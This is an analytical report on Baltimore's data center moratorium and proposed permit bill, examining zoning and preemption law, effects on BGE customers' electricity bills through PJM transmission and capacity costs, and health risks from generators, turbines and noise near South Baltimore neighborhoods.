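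The moratorium's short length also helps the city defend it. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that 32 months of building moratoriums near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners. The Court suggested that pauses longer than a year might deserve more skepticism. Baltimore's pause is much less severe than a ban on all construction because it stops only one use. An extension would be easier to defend if the city could show that it was using the time to write rules.

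The city could not defend a permanent ban by arguing that it was temporary, but an owner who could still build a warehouse or factory would struggle to prove that the ban had made the land worthless. An owner who bought the land specifically for a data center would have a somewhat better claim, especially if the city had already issued permits.

The wording could cause more trouble, as it might in Harford County, whose ban does not define data centers. It is unclear whether anyone has sued over that ban. Even a successful challenge there might not help a developer much, because the county's older code did not permit data centers either. If a court struck down a vague ban in Baltimore, the developer could rely on the city's existing rules, which are less clear about whether data centers are allowed.

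When a Baltimore funeral home wanted to add a crematorium, the York Road Partnership, a community group, argued that a crematorium was an incinerator and therefore illegal under the city's incinerator ban. The zoning board and the circuit court disagreed, according to an appellate opinion from Maryland Courts. The group also accused the board of leaving the question of health effects to the state's environment department. Porter's assessment could make it harder to leave that question to the state when the proposal is a data center, because the Council would have its own health review to consider.

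Neighbors in the same case relied on § 1-203, under which the stricter of two conflicting zoning rules applies. If Porter's bill took effect during the moratorium, the city could use that section to argue that the stricter prohibition still applied. Adding a sentence to the bill to preserve the moratorium would be safer.

A ban would not bind later Councils. *MBC Realty, LLC v. Mayor of Baltimore* describes how the city made an exception to its billboard moratorium for a downtown arena. In September 2002, councilmembers received bills to make new billboards on publicly owned stadiums and arenas a conditional use in one type of district, and to grant that use to the city as the arena's owner. The bills apparently became law in 2003, judging by their ordinance numbers.

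The Council could do the same for a data center. Under a permanent ban, it would have to change the prohibition and then approve the project. Under Porter's bill, it would only have to approve the project. Opponents are right that the bill makes approval easier, although a Council determined to allow one data center could pass both measures together.

The state could override the city more thoroughly, because the legislature gave Baltimore its zoning powers and could limit them. Maryland's highest court held in *Washington County v. Perennial Solar* (2019) that state approval of large solar projects takes precedence over local zoning. Section 10-202 has no equivalent rule for data centers, but a state law could create one that overrides a permit process as well as a ban.

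### Porter's worry about a federal challenge

It is unclear which law or order Porter expected the federal government to use against the moratorium. President Trump signed two relevant executive orders in 2025. The first, in July, aimed to speed up federal permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. The second, in December, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

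The December order also called for a proposal asking Congress to override some state AI laws. It told officials to leave out laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Neither order repealed local zoning, and a president usually cannot do that without authority from Congress. A lawsuit would still need a federal statute or a constitutional argument. The orders make Porter's concern understandable, but they offer little evidence that the moratorium was about to disappear.

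Congress could limit local power over data centers, as it did with cell towers. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, local governments keep their zoning power over cell towers but can't use it to prohibit wireless service altogether. They also have to put refusals in writing and support them with substantial evidence. Under a similar law for data centers, a blanket ban would be hard to defend in court, while a permit process with clear standards might survive.

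That is the best case for Porter's bill as protection against federal action, but it depends on what Congress passed, because a broader law could override permits too. A data center on federal land might be exempt from city zoning under either approach. Baltimore could also prepare for a law that overrode only bans by writing a ban with a backup permit process that took effect only if a court struck the ban down. Residents might distrust even that, but the city would accept no applications while the ban remained valid.

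### Two projects on the same industrial site

Suppose two companies want the same industrial lot in South Baltimore. One proposes a 5 MW data center and the other a 60 MW one. Both would store and process data for customers elsewhere, and neither qualifies for the moratorium's exclusions. Running at full power all year, the smaller would use as much electricity as about 4,000 homes and the larger as much as nearly 50,000.

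| Law in force | 5 MW project | 60 MW project |
|---|---|---|
| Current moratorium | Existing zoning code decides | Prohibited |
| Moratorium lapses with no replacement | Existing zoning code decides | Existing zoning code decides |
| Bill 26-0174 | Council approval and health assessment, unless the bill has a higher size threshold | Council approval and health assessment, if the district allows applications |
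| Community Law Center draft | Zoning board approval | Zoning board approval |
| Permanent ban using the moratorium's definition | Existing zoning code decides | Prohibited |
| Permanent ban on every size | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The end of the moratorium would not affect the 5 MW project, because the moratorium never covered it. If the zoning administrator considers a data center a permitted industrial use, the company might be able to build now without a Council vote or a public hearing. If Porter's bill covers smaller facilities, it would restrict the project.

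For the 60 MW project, Porter's bill would be more permissive than the moratorium but could be stricter than letting the moratorium lapse. The company would have to get the Council's approval and pass a health assessment. Under the Community Law Center's draft, it would need only the zoning board's approval, but the building would have to meet detailed standards. The draft sets no upper limit on power, but a project that size might still fail the noise or setback standards.

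The second company could also try to stay under the 10 MW threshold by proposing seven separate 9 MW buildings, for a total of 63 MW. Cohen's original definition covers a "facility or a portion of a facility", so the city could argue that a shared campus is one facility. The company might answer that each building has its own lot, owner and electrical connection. The Community Law Center's draft avoids much of this argument because, as Shen reported, its definition covers "a building or group of buildings".

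A short gap after the moratorium would be less dangerous than it appears. In Maryland, a developer generally gains a protected right to finish a project only after getting a valid permit and visibly starting construction. Until then, the Council can usually change the zoning rules. The 60 MW company would struggle to design its building, get permits and break ground within a few weeks unless it had done much of the work during the moratorium. The 5 MW company could move faster, especially if it planned to put its computers in an existing warehouse.

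## Would a ban protect residents' electricity bills?

High bills helped Council President Cohen make the case for the moratorium. But a ban in Baltimore would do little about most of the costs that data centers already add to those bills, because those costs come largely from data centers in other states. A ban could still spare BGE's customers the cost of equipment for a large data center in the city. That cost could be considerable if the project failed.

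### How a data center can raise a household's bill

A BGE bill has two main parts. The delivery charge pays for the local wires and substations that bring power to homes. The supply charge pays for the electricity itself, for high-voltage transmission lines and for "capacity", a commitment by power plants to be available when demand is highest.

A large data center often needs a new substation and heavier cables. BGE pays for this equipment first, then recovers the money from its customers over decades, along with taxes and a profit. This cost depends more on whether the data center is in BGE's territory than on whether it is in the city. BGE also serves Baltimore County and charges households there the same rates as in the city. Equipment for the proposed data center in Woodlawn could therefore raise bills in Baltimore even if the city had banned data centers.

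A data center can also lower other people's bills if it pays enough toward the fixed costs of the local grid. Households are most at risk when a customer uses much less power than BGE planned for, or never arrives.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *PJM Transmission Cost Impacts on Electricity Customers in Maryland* (2026) distinguishes local transmission projects from regional ones. BGE plans its own local projects and its customers pay the whole cost, so a data center in Baltimore could also raise their bills this way. PJM, which operates the power grid for Washington and all or part of 13 states, plans the regional projects and divides their cost among zones that roughly match the utilities' territories. A zone's payment depends partly on its share of peak demand and partly on its estimated use of the new line. Baltimore households can therefore pay for lines that PJM ordered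 because of data centers in Virginia.

PJM also buys capacity for the whole region at auction. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts offers from power plants to cover the total. When PJM expects more data centers, it has to buy more capacity, and the price rises if few new plants are ready. Existing plants get the higher price too, so a new data center in Ohio can raise what a family in Baltimore pays for a plant that is already running. The data center's location matters mainly when the lines into BGE's zone cannot carry enough power, because the zone can then have a higher price of its own.

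BGE told CBS News that supply prices are outside its control and that delivery rates "reflect the investments BGE makes in energy infrastructure". This account is only partly right, because the supply charge also pays for BGE's own transmission lines.

### The Baltimore Peninsula project

The largest local example so far is at the Baltimore Peninsula, where BGE planned to spend more than $500 million on equipment for a development that mostly did not happen. In 2016, the sportswear company Under Armour planned a headquarters there for about 10,000 employees, as part of 14 million square feet of new buildings. BGE planned its substations and lines for a development of that size.

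Under Armour scaled back its plans in 2017. The site, then called Port Covington, was a possible second headquarters for Amazon. Three cybersecurity companies later committed to moving there but changed their plans. By early 2026, half of the shops and offices in the finished tenth of the development were empty, according to Maryland's *Office of People's Counsel Petition for an Investigatory Docket*. But a spokesperson for the development said in CBS News' *Maryland consumer watchdog calls for investigation into BGE's stalled Baltimore Peninsula project* that tenants had leased almost 70 percent of the shops and offices. Both figures could be right, since some of those tenants had not opened yet.

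BGE's cost estimate to PJM for the transmission work nearly quadrupled, from $105 million in 2019 to $407.25 million in September 2022. The Office of People's Counsel learned the date of that increase only in January 2026, after asking PJM about the project's costs. The work included a new substation and four underground lines. BGE now expected to finish them at the end of 2028, two years late.

ENR's *Baltimore Utility Sidelines Underground Transmission Line Project* reports that BGE's parent company, Exelon, blamed the project's higher cost partly on increases of 27 percent in labor costs and 50 percent in materials. Those increases explain only a small part of the change, because a 50 percent rise in every cost would have brought the original $105 million to about $158 million. BGE also had to design an unusual two-story substation to fit the land, and it added contractor crews and extended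 their working hours.

BGE was also spending money on the local distribution system. It had finished one substation for $41.8 million and started another in 2023. The Office of People's Counsel estimated that customers would eventually pay at least $2 billion for the whole plan, because BGE would collect profits and taxes on its investment as long as the equipment was in use.

### The petition and the pause

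On February 24, 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked the Public Service Commission to investigate the project. The office wanted BGE to disclose the full cost, its forecasts of demand since 2016 and the customers it expected to serve, but did not ask the commission to stop the project.

Without an investigation, BGE would probably build the transmission lines before any regulator decided whether they were necessary. PJM checks only whether a local project would harm the rest of the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission rates, would hear a challenge to the cost only after BGE finished the work, and would start by presuming that the spending was prudent. Maryland reviewed the siting of overhead lines but exempted underground ones. But BGE had told the public that the state commission "reviewed and approved" the project, a claim the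 petition calls incorrect.

BGE defended the project to CBS News as a way to keep service reliable throughout South Baltimore, where it already had tens of thousands of customers. It also said that customers would not start paying for the equipment until it was running. In a statement that ENR quoted, BGE added that some of the area's equipment dates from the 1950s and becomes riskier every day it stays in service.

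Aging equipment is a good reason to spend money, but in its filings to PJM, BGE had described the problem as "new distribution customer load" on the peninsula. BGE could strengthen its case by saying how much of the $407 million it would need to spend even if nobody built anything else there.

In March BGE paused design and engineering work on the transmission lines. The Banner reported that State Senate President Bill Ferguson credited the pause to months of community engagement and advocacy. BGE called the pause temporary and said the area's reliability needs had not changed. David Lapp of the Office of People's Counsel welcomed the pause but pointed out that BGE was still expanding its distribution system for the same missing customers. It is unclear whether the Public Service Commission ever opened the investigation.

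### Whether the lines were meant for a data center

BGE's original plan, from 2016, was for offices, shops and homes. BGE first presented the transmission lines to PJM in 2019, years before the current boom in AI data centers.

The suspicion comes from BGE's most recent update to PJM, in which BGE reported that a developer had supplied new figures for the peninsula, 392 MW in total and 225 MW "diversified", which usually means adjusted for customers reaching their peak demand at different times. BGE did not name the developer, and the site's main developer had left in 2025. Spread over all 14 million square feet of the original plan, 225 MW comes to about 16 watts per square foot, which seems high for offices and apartments. But Under Armour's plan also included a factory, and BGE may have allowed for electric heating and vehicles, so the figure alone does not indicate a data center.

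The former lead developer acknowledged interest from data center companies, so it is reasonable to ask who would have used the power. But no known document shows that BGE designed the lines for a data center.

Households could have paid for unused lines even if no one had ever proposed a data center. A ban would give BGE one less reason to revive the project. But if BGE built the lines anyway, a ban would exclude one of the few kinds of customer that could use that much power and share the cost.

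### Paying for data centers in Virginia

BGE is also responsible for transmission projects in central Maryland that PJM ordered because of rapid data center growth in Northern Virginia. They include several 500-kilovolt lines and new substations. BGE estimated their cost at $634 million, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (*OPC asks federal regulators to deny BGE financial incentives*). BGE had asked FERC to let it start earning a profit on the work before finishing it. FERC had already agreed that BGE could recover its spending even if it never completed the projects.

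PJM divides the cost of regional projects among zones, so BGE's customers will pay only part of the $634 million, but they will also pay for lines that other companies build. In a complaint to FERC on May 7, 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) calculated that PJM had assigned Maryland $2.0 billion of the construction costs from its last three rounds of regional projects. The office said data centers outside the state were overwhelmingly responsible for those projects. Marylanders would pay about $1.6 billion of the resulting charges in the first ten years.

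Members of Maryland's congressional delegation supported the complaint in July. In a letter reproduced in WKIK's *Maryland Democrats Urge FERC to Protect Marylanders from Rising Electricity Costs*, they put the ten-year cost at roughly $345 for the average residential customer, or a little under $3 a month. A city ban would not reduce that amount because PJM has already approved the projects and divided up the costs.

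The three rounds cost more than $22 billion in all, so Maryland's share is about 9 percent. That is roughly in line with the state's 8 percent share of the region's peak demand, but out of proportion to its need for the new lines. Maryland is responsible for only 2 percent of the region's growth in demand from 2025 to 2030, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Electric transmission costs have soared for Maryland customers*.

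Kelly Schulz, who heads the Maryland Tech Council, told The Daily Record (2026) that Maryland's electricity prices have many causes, "most notably that the state imports 60% of its power". She has a point, because a state that imports so much needs strong transmission lines to its neighbors. But the Maryland Office of People's Counsel attributes $2.7 billion of Maryland's regional transmission costs between 2010 and 2030 to growing demand, most recently from data centers in other states, and $1.6 billion to other causes.

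The complaint, still pending in August, would have FERC make PJM charge these costs to the zones where the data centers are, and eventually to the data centers themselves. If FERC made PJM charge by zone, BGE's customers would pay less for Virginia's data centers but more for any that opened in BGE's own zone. Keeping data centers out of Baltimore would then protect residents' bills more than it does now. Charging the data centers directly would largely remove that advantage, because the companies would pay for the lines wherever they built.

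### Capacity prices and BGE bills

The price of capacity has risen more than tenfold since the year that began in June 2024, even though a negotiated cap has held it down in the last three auctions (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026).

| Year beginning June 1 | Regional price per MW per day | Estimated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | Cap not yet in effect |
| 2025 | $269.92 | Cap not yet in effect |
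| 2026 | $329.17 | $389 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $530 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | Nearly $555 |

At the current price of $329.17 per megawatt per day, capacity for a home that draws 2 kilowatts (0.002 MW) when demand peaks costs about 66 cents a day, or $20 a month, before the extra amount for reserves.

The average BGE household is paying about $16.49 a month more for capacity in 2026–27 than it did two years earlier, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimates in *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*. A credit of about $4.20 a month, resulting from a rule change involving two local power plants, reduces the increase to about $12. The office's *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices* predicts little change in the effect on bills in 2027–28. The capacity price for the following year is slightly lower.

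Data centers did not cause all of this increase. In the auction for 2025–26, the price in BGE's zone was $466, compared with $270 for most of the region. Utility Dive reported that the rise in BGE's zone was mainly due to an arrangement to keep the Brandon Shores and Wagner power plants open past their planned retirement. PJM had left both plants out of the auction even though they would keep running. When PJM included them in the next auction, BGE's price fell to the regional level, where it has stayed.

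Data centers explain much of the cost across the region. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion total to data centers, or more than a third. Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion total to them.

A ban in Baltimore would barely affect the regional price. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) records a shortage of 6,831 MW against its reliability target. Even without one 60 MW data center, PJM would still have been far short and the price would have been at the cap. A ban might matter more if BGE's zone again ran short of power and had its own higher price. Power plants in the zone sold only 2,289 MW of capacity in the latest auction, while BGE's peak demand is about 6,600 MW, so the zone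 relies heavily on power from elsewhere.

PJM's next capacity auction is due on December 9, 2026. On November 27, the Office of People's Counsel and its counterparts in four other states asked FERC to postpone it, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). They want a separate auction for data centers, so that the companies pay for the capacity they need. PJM called this a "sweeping change" that FERC could not reasonably settle in an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction. It also argued that removing data centers' demand could make the grid less reliable. A separate auction would probably protect Baltimore residents' bills far more than a city ban would, if PJM could run one without leaving the region short of power.

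### What the Utility RELIEF Act makes large users pay

The Maryland General Assembly has tried to make data centers in the state pay their own way. Its *Utility RELIEF (Reducing Energy Load Inflation for Everyday Families) Act*, which Governor Moore approved in 2026, strengthens a 2025 law that ordered special electricity rates for very large customers. The 2025 law covered customers that used at least 100 MW and whose average use was near 80 percent of their maximum. The new act lowers those thresholds to 25 MW and 60 percent, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*.

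These customers are supposed to pay for connecting to the grid, including transmission costs. Unless they supply all their own electricity, they are also supposed to pay for the capacity that PJM buys to serve them. The Maryland Governor's Office promoted the rules as a way of "neutralizing their impact on the grid and Marylanders' energy bills".

The act declares that households should not bear the financial risks of large customers, but it leaves the details to the Public Service Commission. How close it comes to that goal will depend on the rates. The commission was still taking comments in August. Its staff had drafted model rates that dealt with many of the problems, but the Maryland Office of People's Counsel warned that these "will not fully insulate" other customers. The office wanted companies to provide financial security before BGE included them in its forecasts, and to keep paying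 for local transmission lines if they left early.

The act also extends the state's siting review from overhead transmission lines to underground ones and requires a utility to present alternatives and the cost to customers (Lapp, 2026). This closes the gap that the Baltimore Peninsula project exposed. If BGE revives its four lines, it will probably have to justify them to the commission first.

### What the act leaves to other customers

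Maryland cannot set electricity rates for a data center in Virginia, so under the act, Baltimore households still pay for regional lines and higher capacity prices that data centers elsewhere have caused.

A data center in Maryland could raise other people's bills even if it paid for all its own capacity. When its demand pushes up the auction price, every customer pays more for the capacity they were already using. The company's payment covers its own share at the new price, not the increase for everyone else.

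The act's special rates also do not apply to data centers below 25 MW. For projects between 10 and 25 MW, a city ban with the moratorium's threshold would protect BGE's customers in a way that the state law does not.

Households could also pay to supply data centers that nobody builds, because PJM buys capacity according to forecasts of demand. In August, Amazon abandoned its plan for a data center in Calvert County. The state registry of data centers should make these forecasts more reliable, but utilities can keep including unregistered projects in them until July 2027.

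PJM's proposed emergency capacity purchase would make errors in those forecasts more expensive, because PJM would commit to paying for the capacity for 15 years instead of buying it one year at a time. PJM planned to assign BGE's zone the cost of 18.9 MW, which the Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimated could add as much as $79.6 million to residential customers' costs. The office asked the commission to require data centers either to promise to pay by October 21 or to reduce their use when demand peaked. PJM aimed to finish the purchase by December 2, and it is unclear whether the commission acted in time.

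The 18.9 MW comes from BGE's forecast of large new customers, which it gave PJM in 2025, before Baltimore had a moratorium. It is unclear whether any of those customers planned to build in the city. If one did, the moratorium would be a good reason for BGE to leave that customer out of its next forecast, and a permanent ban would be a reason to keep leaving it out.

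## What harm could a data center do to its neighbors' health?

Neighbors of a Baltimore data center would be most likely to notice constant noise and diesel exhaust from backup generators. On-site gas turbines would pollute far more than those generators, but a data center powered through BGE would not need turbines. Some of the most alarming figures in the national debate come from sites with such turbines, or from campuses many times larger than a typical industrial lot in Baltimore could hold.

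### Exhaust from backup generators

A data center on grid power burns diesel only when its operators test the backup generators or the power fails. The pollutants in the exhaust that matter most for health are nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, and fine particles (PM2.5), which reach deep into the lungs and contribute to heart disease.

*Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that ten 2.5 MW generators, each tested for 100 hours a year, emit about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. At that rate, the generators for a 60 MW data center in South Baltimore would emit about 29 metric tons a year.

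Records from an actual site suggest a lower figure. The Vantage data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, has 40 emergency generators with a total capacity of 110 MW. Virginia DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, puts their 2025 emissions at 17.7 tons of nitrogen oxides and half a ton of fine particles in its *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026). Scaled down to 60 MW, those emissions would be just under 10 tons of nitrogen oxides and about 0.3 tons of fine particles.

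Generator exhaust adds up where data centers cluster. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University mapped emissions from 138 data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest concentration in the world. According to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*, the data centers' generators produced 11 percent of the nitrogen oxides from the region's stationary sources, though cars and trucks emitted far more. The generators emitted only about 4 to 7 percent of what their permits allowed. A grid emergency could raise that share, and in January the federal government let a regional grid operator ask data centers to run their generators during a winter storm.

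Measurements from the same area are fairly reassuring about ordinary days. Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026) reports readings from sensors in Loudoun's "Data Center Alley" from March to June. Average nitrogen dioxide ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 parts per billion, against an annual federal limit of 53, and the highest reading came from Dulles Airport. Fine particles averaged between 3.6 and 5.8 micrograms per cubic meter, against a limit of 9. One sensor poorly matched the official monitor beside it, but that monitor's readings were also low. Three months of spring readings are not enough to show what would happen if hundreds of generators ran through a long blackout.

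### How Memphis differs

The NAACP's *The People's Report* (2026), on Prince George's County, presents Memphis, Tennessee, as a warning to Maryland. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began building a data center called Colossus 1 in South Memphis, near mostly Black neighborhoods that already had an oil refinery and a steel mill. The company powered the site with about 35 gas turbines that had no permits.

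The report cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 79 percent immediately around the site and 9 percent in nearby Boxtown. Average levels rose by only 3 percent. Peaks can set off asthma attacks, but the 79 percent figure is a poor measure of what most residents breathe over a year.

The evidence is stronger for a larger group of turbines that powers a second data center, Colossus 2, from just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite measurements to compare the air within 5 kilometers of the turbines with the air 10 to 20 kilometers away, and with the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. The increase grew as more turbines arrived, and it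 was the most unusual at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020.

About 116,000 people live in the affected area, three quarters of them Black and 27 percent below the poverty line. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about four premature deaths a year, or between eight and nine under a newer assumption about how particles affect death rates. These estimates exclude asthma, ozone and the particles the turbines emit directly.

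| Source | Approximate capacity | Nitrogen oxides per year |
|---|---|---|
| Southaven turbines, most without full emission controls | 1,500 MW in May 2026 | 1,900 metric tons |
| Vantage turbines, with controls | 132 MW | 27 tons |
| Vantage backup generators | 110 MW | 17.7 tons |
| Backup generators for a 60 MW data center in Baltimore (estimate) | 60 MW | 10 to 30 tons |

The Baltimore data center would emit far less over a year than the Southaven fleet, mainly because its generators would rarely run. But during a blackout, 60 MW of diesel generators running together would emit about 290 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, based on the Texas figures. The whole Southaven fleet averaged 216 kilograms an hour. Neighbors of even a medium-sized data center therefore have reason to ask what happens during a long outage, especially in summer.

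Selective catalytic reduction, which uses a chemical reaction to remove nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust, would prevent about 88 percent of the deaths that Qiang and colleagues attribute to the Southaven fleet. But it does little to reduce particles. Vantage's eight turbines have this equipment, and Virginia DEQ calculated that they still emitted 38.4 tons of fine particles in 2025, about 77 times as much as the backup generators. The agency had no test results for particles and used the maximum rate in the permit, so the real figure may be lower.

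Vantage's neighbors and the state disagree about how much harm its emissions do. A study for the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Clouds of Data and Pollution* campaign estimated 17 to 33 additional premature deaths over five years if Vantage emitted everything its permit allows. Virginia DEQ replied that actual emissions were 47 percent of the permit limit for nitrogen oxides and 69 percent for fine particles. Using those figures would probably cut the estimate by a third to a half. The agency also objected to the study's simplified air model. It said the model had overpredicted particles at least fivefold in another case, though the agency could compare only one location. The Southaven death estimates rely on the same model, but the satellite measurements don't.

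Smoke from Canadian wildfires made particle levels in Loudoun unusually high in 2023, so another of the agency's arguments, that levels fell in 2024 after the turbines started, is weak.

Data centers could still bring turbines to Baltimore. Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, and under the Utility RELIEF Act, large users that supply all their own electricity avoid paying for grid capacity. The act is meant to protect households' electricity bills, but it could encourage companies to generate power beside people's homes unless the city prohibits it.

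Grid power also causes pollution, mostly away from the data center. After counting the sulfur dioxide and particles from coal plants, Qiang and colleagues found that the Southaven turbines did about as much total damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid. For Baltimore, that pollution could come from nearby, because the Brandon Shores coal plant is just south of the city.

### Constant noise

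Noise is the harm that researchers know least about. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) found no peer-reviewed noise measurements of any named large data center in the United States and no studies of the neighbors' health. The published readings range from 39 to more than 70 decibels. They can't be combined into a typical level because they were taken at different distances, and many come from residents' own meters.

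The complaints are more consistent than the noise readings. Most of the neighbors describe a steady low hum, which comes from fans and transformers. A fan's main tone depends on how often its blades pass a fixed point, so a six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute hums at 118 cycles a second (6 × 1,180 ÷ 60). Low sounds like this travel far, bend around barriers and pass easily through walls.

Low tones also count for less in dB(A), the usual measure of noise. At Vantage, a county supervisor measured 51 to 53 decibels at a residential property line, just inside the local limit of 55, but residents still reported a hum and vibration. Baltimore County's task force recommended the same limit. A city rule would protect people better if it also set a limit in dB(C), which gives low tones more weight.

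A smaller data center makes less noise, but in Baltimore it could be close enough to homes to sound just as loud as a larger one farther away. A site with a tenth as much of the same equipment would be about 10 decibels quieter at the same distance. Over open ground, moving about two thirds of the way toward the source adds those 10 decibels back. A 6 MW data center 240 feet from a rowhouse could therefore be about as loud as a 60 MW one 750 feet away, which is Baltimore County's proposed setback.

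Operators can reduce the noise. After residents of the Great Oak neighborhood in Prince William County, Virginia, complained about Amazon's data centers, new fans lowered the noise by about 10 decibels but didn't entirely remove the low tones. Residents estimated the cost at $30 million, which is a good reason to settle the cooling design before construction.

### Water and heat

The NAACP report puts daily water use at about 300,000 gallons for a medium-sized data center and up to five million for a large one. Those figures are second-hand, but the larger one can be checked with basic physics. Evaporating water to carry away one megawatt of heat for a day takes about 9,400 gallons. A data center would need more than 500 MW to evaporate five million gallons a day, which is more than any data center Baltimore is likely to see.

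A 60 MW data center cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 560,000 gallons of water a day at full power, about what 7,000 people use at home. A 10 MW one would use about 94,000 gallons. Other cooling systems need much less. The effect on health would be indirect, through the cost of water and the treatment of the data center's wastewater, which can contain salts, biocides and anti-corrosion chemicals. Prince George's County draws on the Potomac and Patuxent rivers, where drought is a concern, while Baltimore relies mainly on its own reservoirs.

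Spilled fuel is a more local risk. Each backup generator commonly has 10,000 to 50,000 liters of diesel stored beside it, so a site with 24 generators could hold as much as 1.2 million liters.

The evidence that data centers heat whole neighborhoods is poor. Fortune (2026) reported on a study of more than 6,000 data centers, which found that the land around them warmed by an average of 2 degrees Celsius, with effects up to 6.2 miles away. The study measured ground temperature, not air temperature, and the ground warms whenever roofs and pavement replace grass. The Uptime Institute (2026), an industry body, replied that the buildings' own heat could not explain such abrupt increases, and the blogger Andy Masley argued that the method could not support the conclusion.

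The critics are probably right about the distant effects. If the heat from a 60 MW data center spread evenly over a circle 6.2 miles in radius, it would add about 0.2 watts per square meter, roughly a thousandth of average sunlight. People living right beside the cooling equipment could still feel warm exhaust on a hot night, and many Baltimore rowhouses have little shade. Some sites with suitable buildings nearby can use the heat. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a campus study in which data centers could supply up to 40 percent of the heat for a district heating system.

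### Pollution and asthma in South Baltimore

The equity argument starts from the air pollution residents already face. Curtis Bay, in South Baltimore, has a large medical waste incinerator and a coal export terminal that exploded in December 2021. In 2023, residents working with Johns Hopkins, the University of Maryland and the state's environment department confirmed that coal dust was reaching the neighborhood. State health data have long shown that people in Baltimore go to emergency rooms for asthma much more often than Marylanders as a whole, and that Black Marylanders go much more often than white Marylanders.

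These facts support Council President Cohen's broader claim about pollution and health in majority-Black neighborhoods. They don't prove that industry caused any particular share of the asthma, because mold, pests and tobacco smoke inside homes also contribute. Whatever the cause, the same amount of data center exhaust will do more harm where more people already have asthma.

Regional averages can hide local pollution. The NAACP report notes that Maryland exceeded ozone limits on 60 days in 2005 and 13 in 2024, but that studies in Prince George's County found pollution on particular streets that regional monitors missed. To detect such pollution near a proposed site, Baltimore would need measurements from the surrounding blocks.

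The Council could reasonably start with MDEnviroScreen, the state's mapping tool, to see which industrial land is beside people who are already at high risk. The tool labels a census tract "overburdened" if at least three environmental or health indicators are worse than in 75 percent of tracts statewide. The indicators include fine particles, traffic, nearby industrial sites and emergency visits for asthma.

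### What a health equity assessment can do

A health equity assessment would probably follow the usual six steps of a health impact assessment. Reviewers decide whether an assessment is worthwhile, choose which effects and groups to examine, and estimate how the project would change people's exposure. They recommend changes, report to the public and officials, and check the results after the decision.

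Reviewers of a data center in Curtis Bay might measure noise and pollution on the nearest blocks for several months. They would then model the generators during tests and a two-day blackout, and compare the results with where children and people with asthma live. They could recommend moving the generators to the far side of the lot. That recommendation might matter more to those neighbors than a citywide emissions estimate.

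A 2015 evaluation of 23 such reviews in the United States, by Bourcier and colleagues, found that they could affect decisions outside the health field and make officials more aware of health. The evaluation relied partly on interviews with people involved in the reviews, who may have overestimated their influence. It is less certain that a review would change a council's mind about a large, profitable project.

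Requiring a document can also achieve nothing. Montgomery County law requires an equity statement for zoning amendments, but the statement for its data center amendment does not analyze the likely effects. The county's Office of Legislative Oversight deferred that analysis to a later report and noted that its statements are meant to inform the council's decision rather than determine it.

The amendment itself proposed a stronger requirement. To get approval, a developer would have to show that the site would not have a disproportionate negative impact on overburdened or underserved communities. A tract counts as underserved if at least half its residents are nonwhite, which describes much of Baltimore, so the overburdened test would distinguish better between sites in the city.

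To make Porter's assessment binding, the bill would have to tie the Council's vote to the assessment's findings. It could limit how much a project may increase pollution and noise at the nearest home, and bar the Council from approving a project that exceeded either limit. It could also let the Health Department choose the reviewers, who would be paid by the developer, and require monitoring after the building opened. New Jersey's environmental justice law goes further. For some kinds of polluting facilities, it generally requires the state to refuse a new one that would add disproportionately to the burdens of an overburdened community. The NAACP report recommends a similar law for Maryland, the proposed CHERISH Act.

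### Whether permit conditions would be enough

Supporters of a permit process can reasonably argue that conditions would prevent much of the harm. The most useful condition would ban gas turbines as a source of everyday power. The city could also require cleaner generators, since those at Vantage meet only an older federal standard and newer models emit about 90 percent less nitrogen oxide. Operators could test generators one at a time, on weekday afternoons when the air is clear.

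A Baltimore rule should be worded to cover rented and portable equipment from the first day. Mississippi let the Southaven turbines run without ordinary permits because it treated them as mobile and temporary, but the fleet will have been there for nearly two years by the time most of the permissions expire. Baltimore would also have to inspect the site, and no condition could prevent a blackout.

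Residents of an overburdened area can argue that they should not have to accept any more pollution, even if the city carefully limits it, because they already bear more than their share. Each new facility may add only a small amount that officials find tolerable, but residents breathe the combined pollution from all of them. The American Lung Association holds that no level of fine particles is safe.

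That is a strong argument against putting a data center with turbines in Curtis Bay. It is harder to apply to one with clean backup generators, because the lot probably wouldn't stay empty if the data center weren't built. A warehouse with diesel trucks arriving every day could pollute the air more, and might not need a Council vote. To stop adding pollution to these neighborhoods, the city would need a limit that also covered warehouses and factories.
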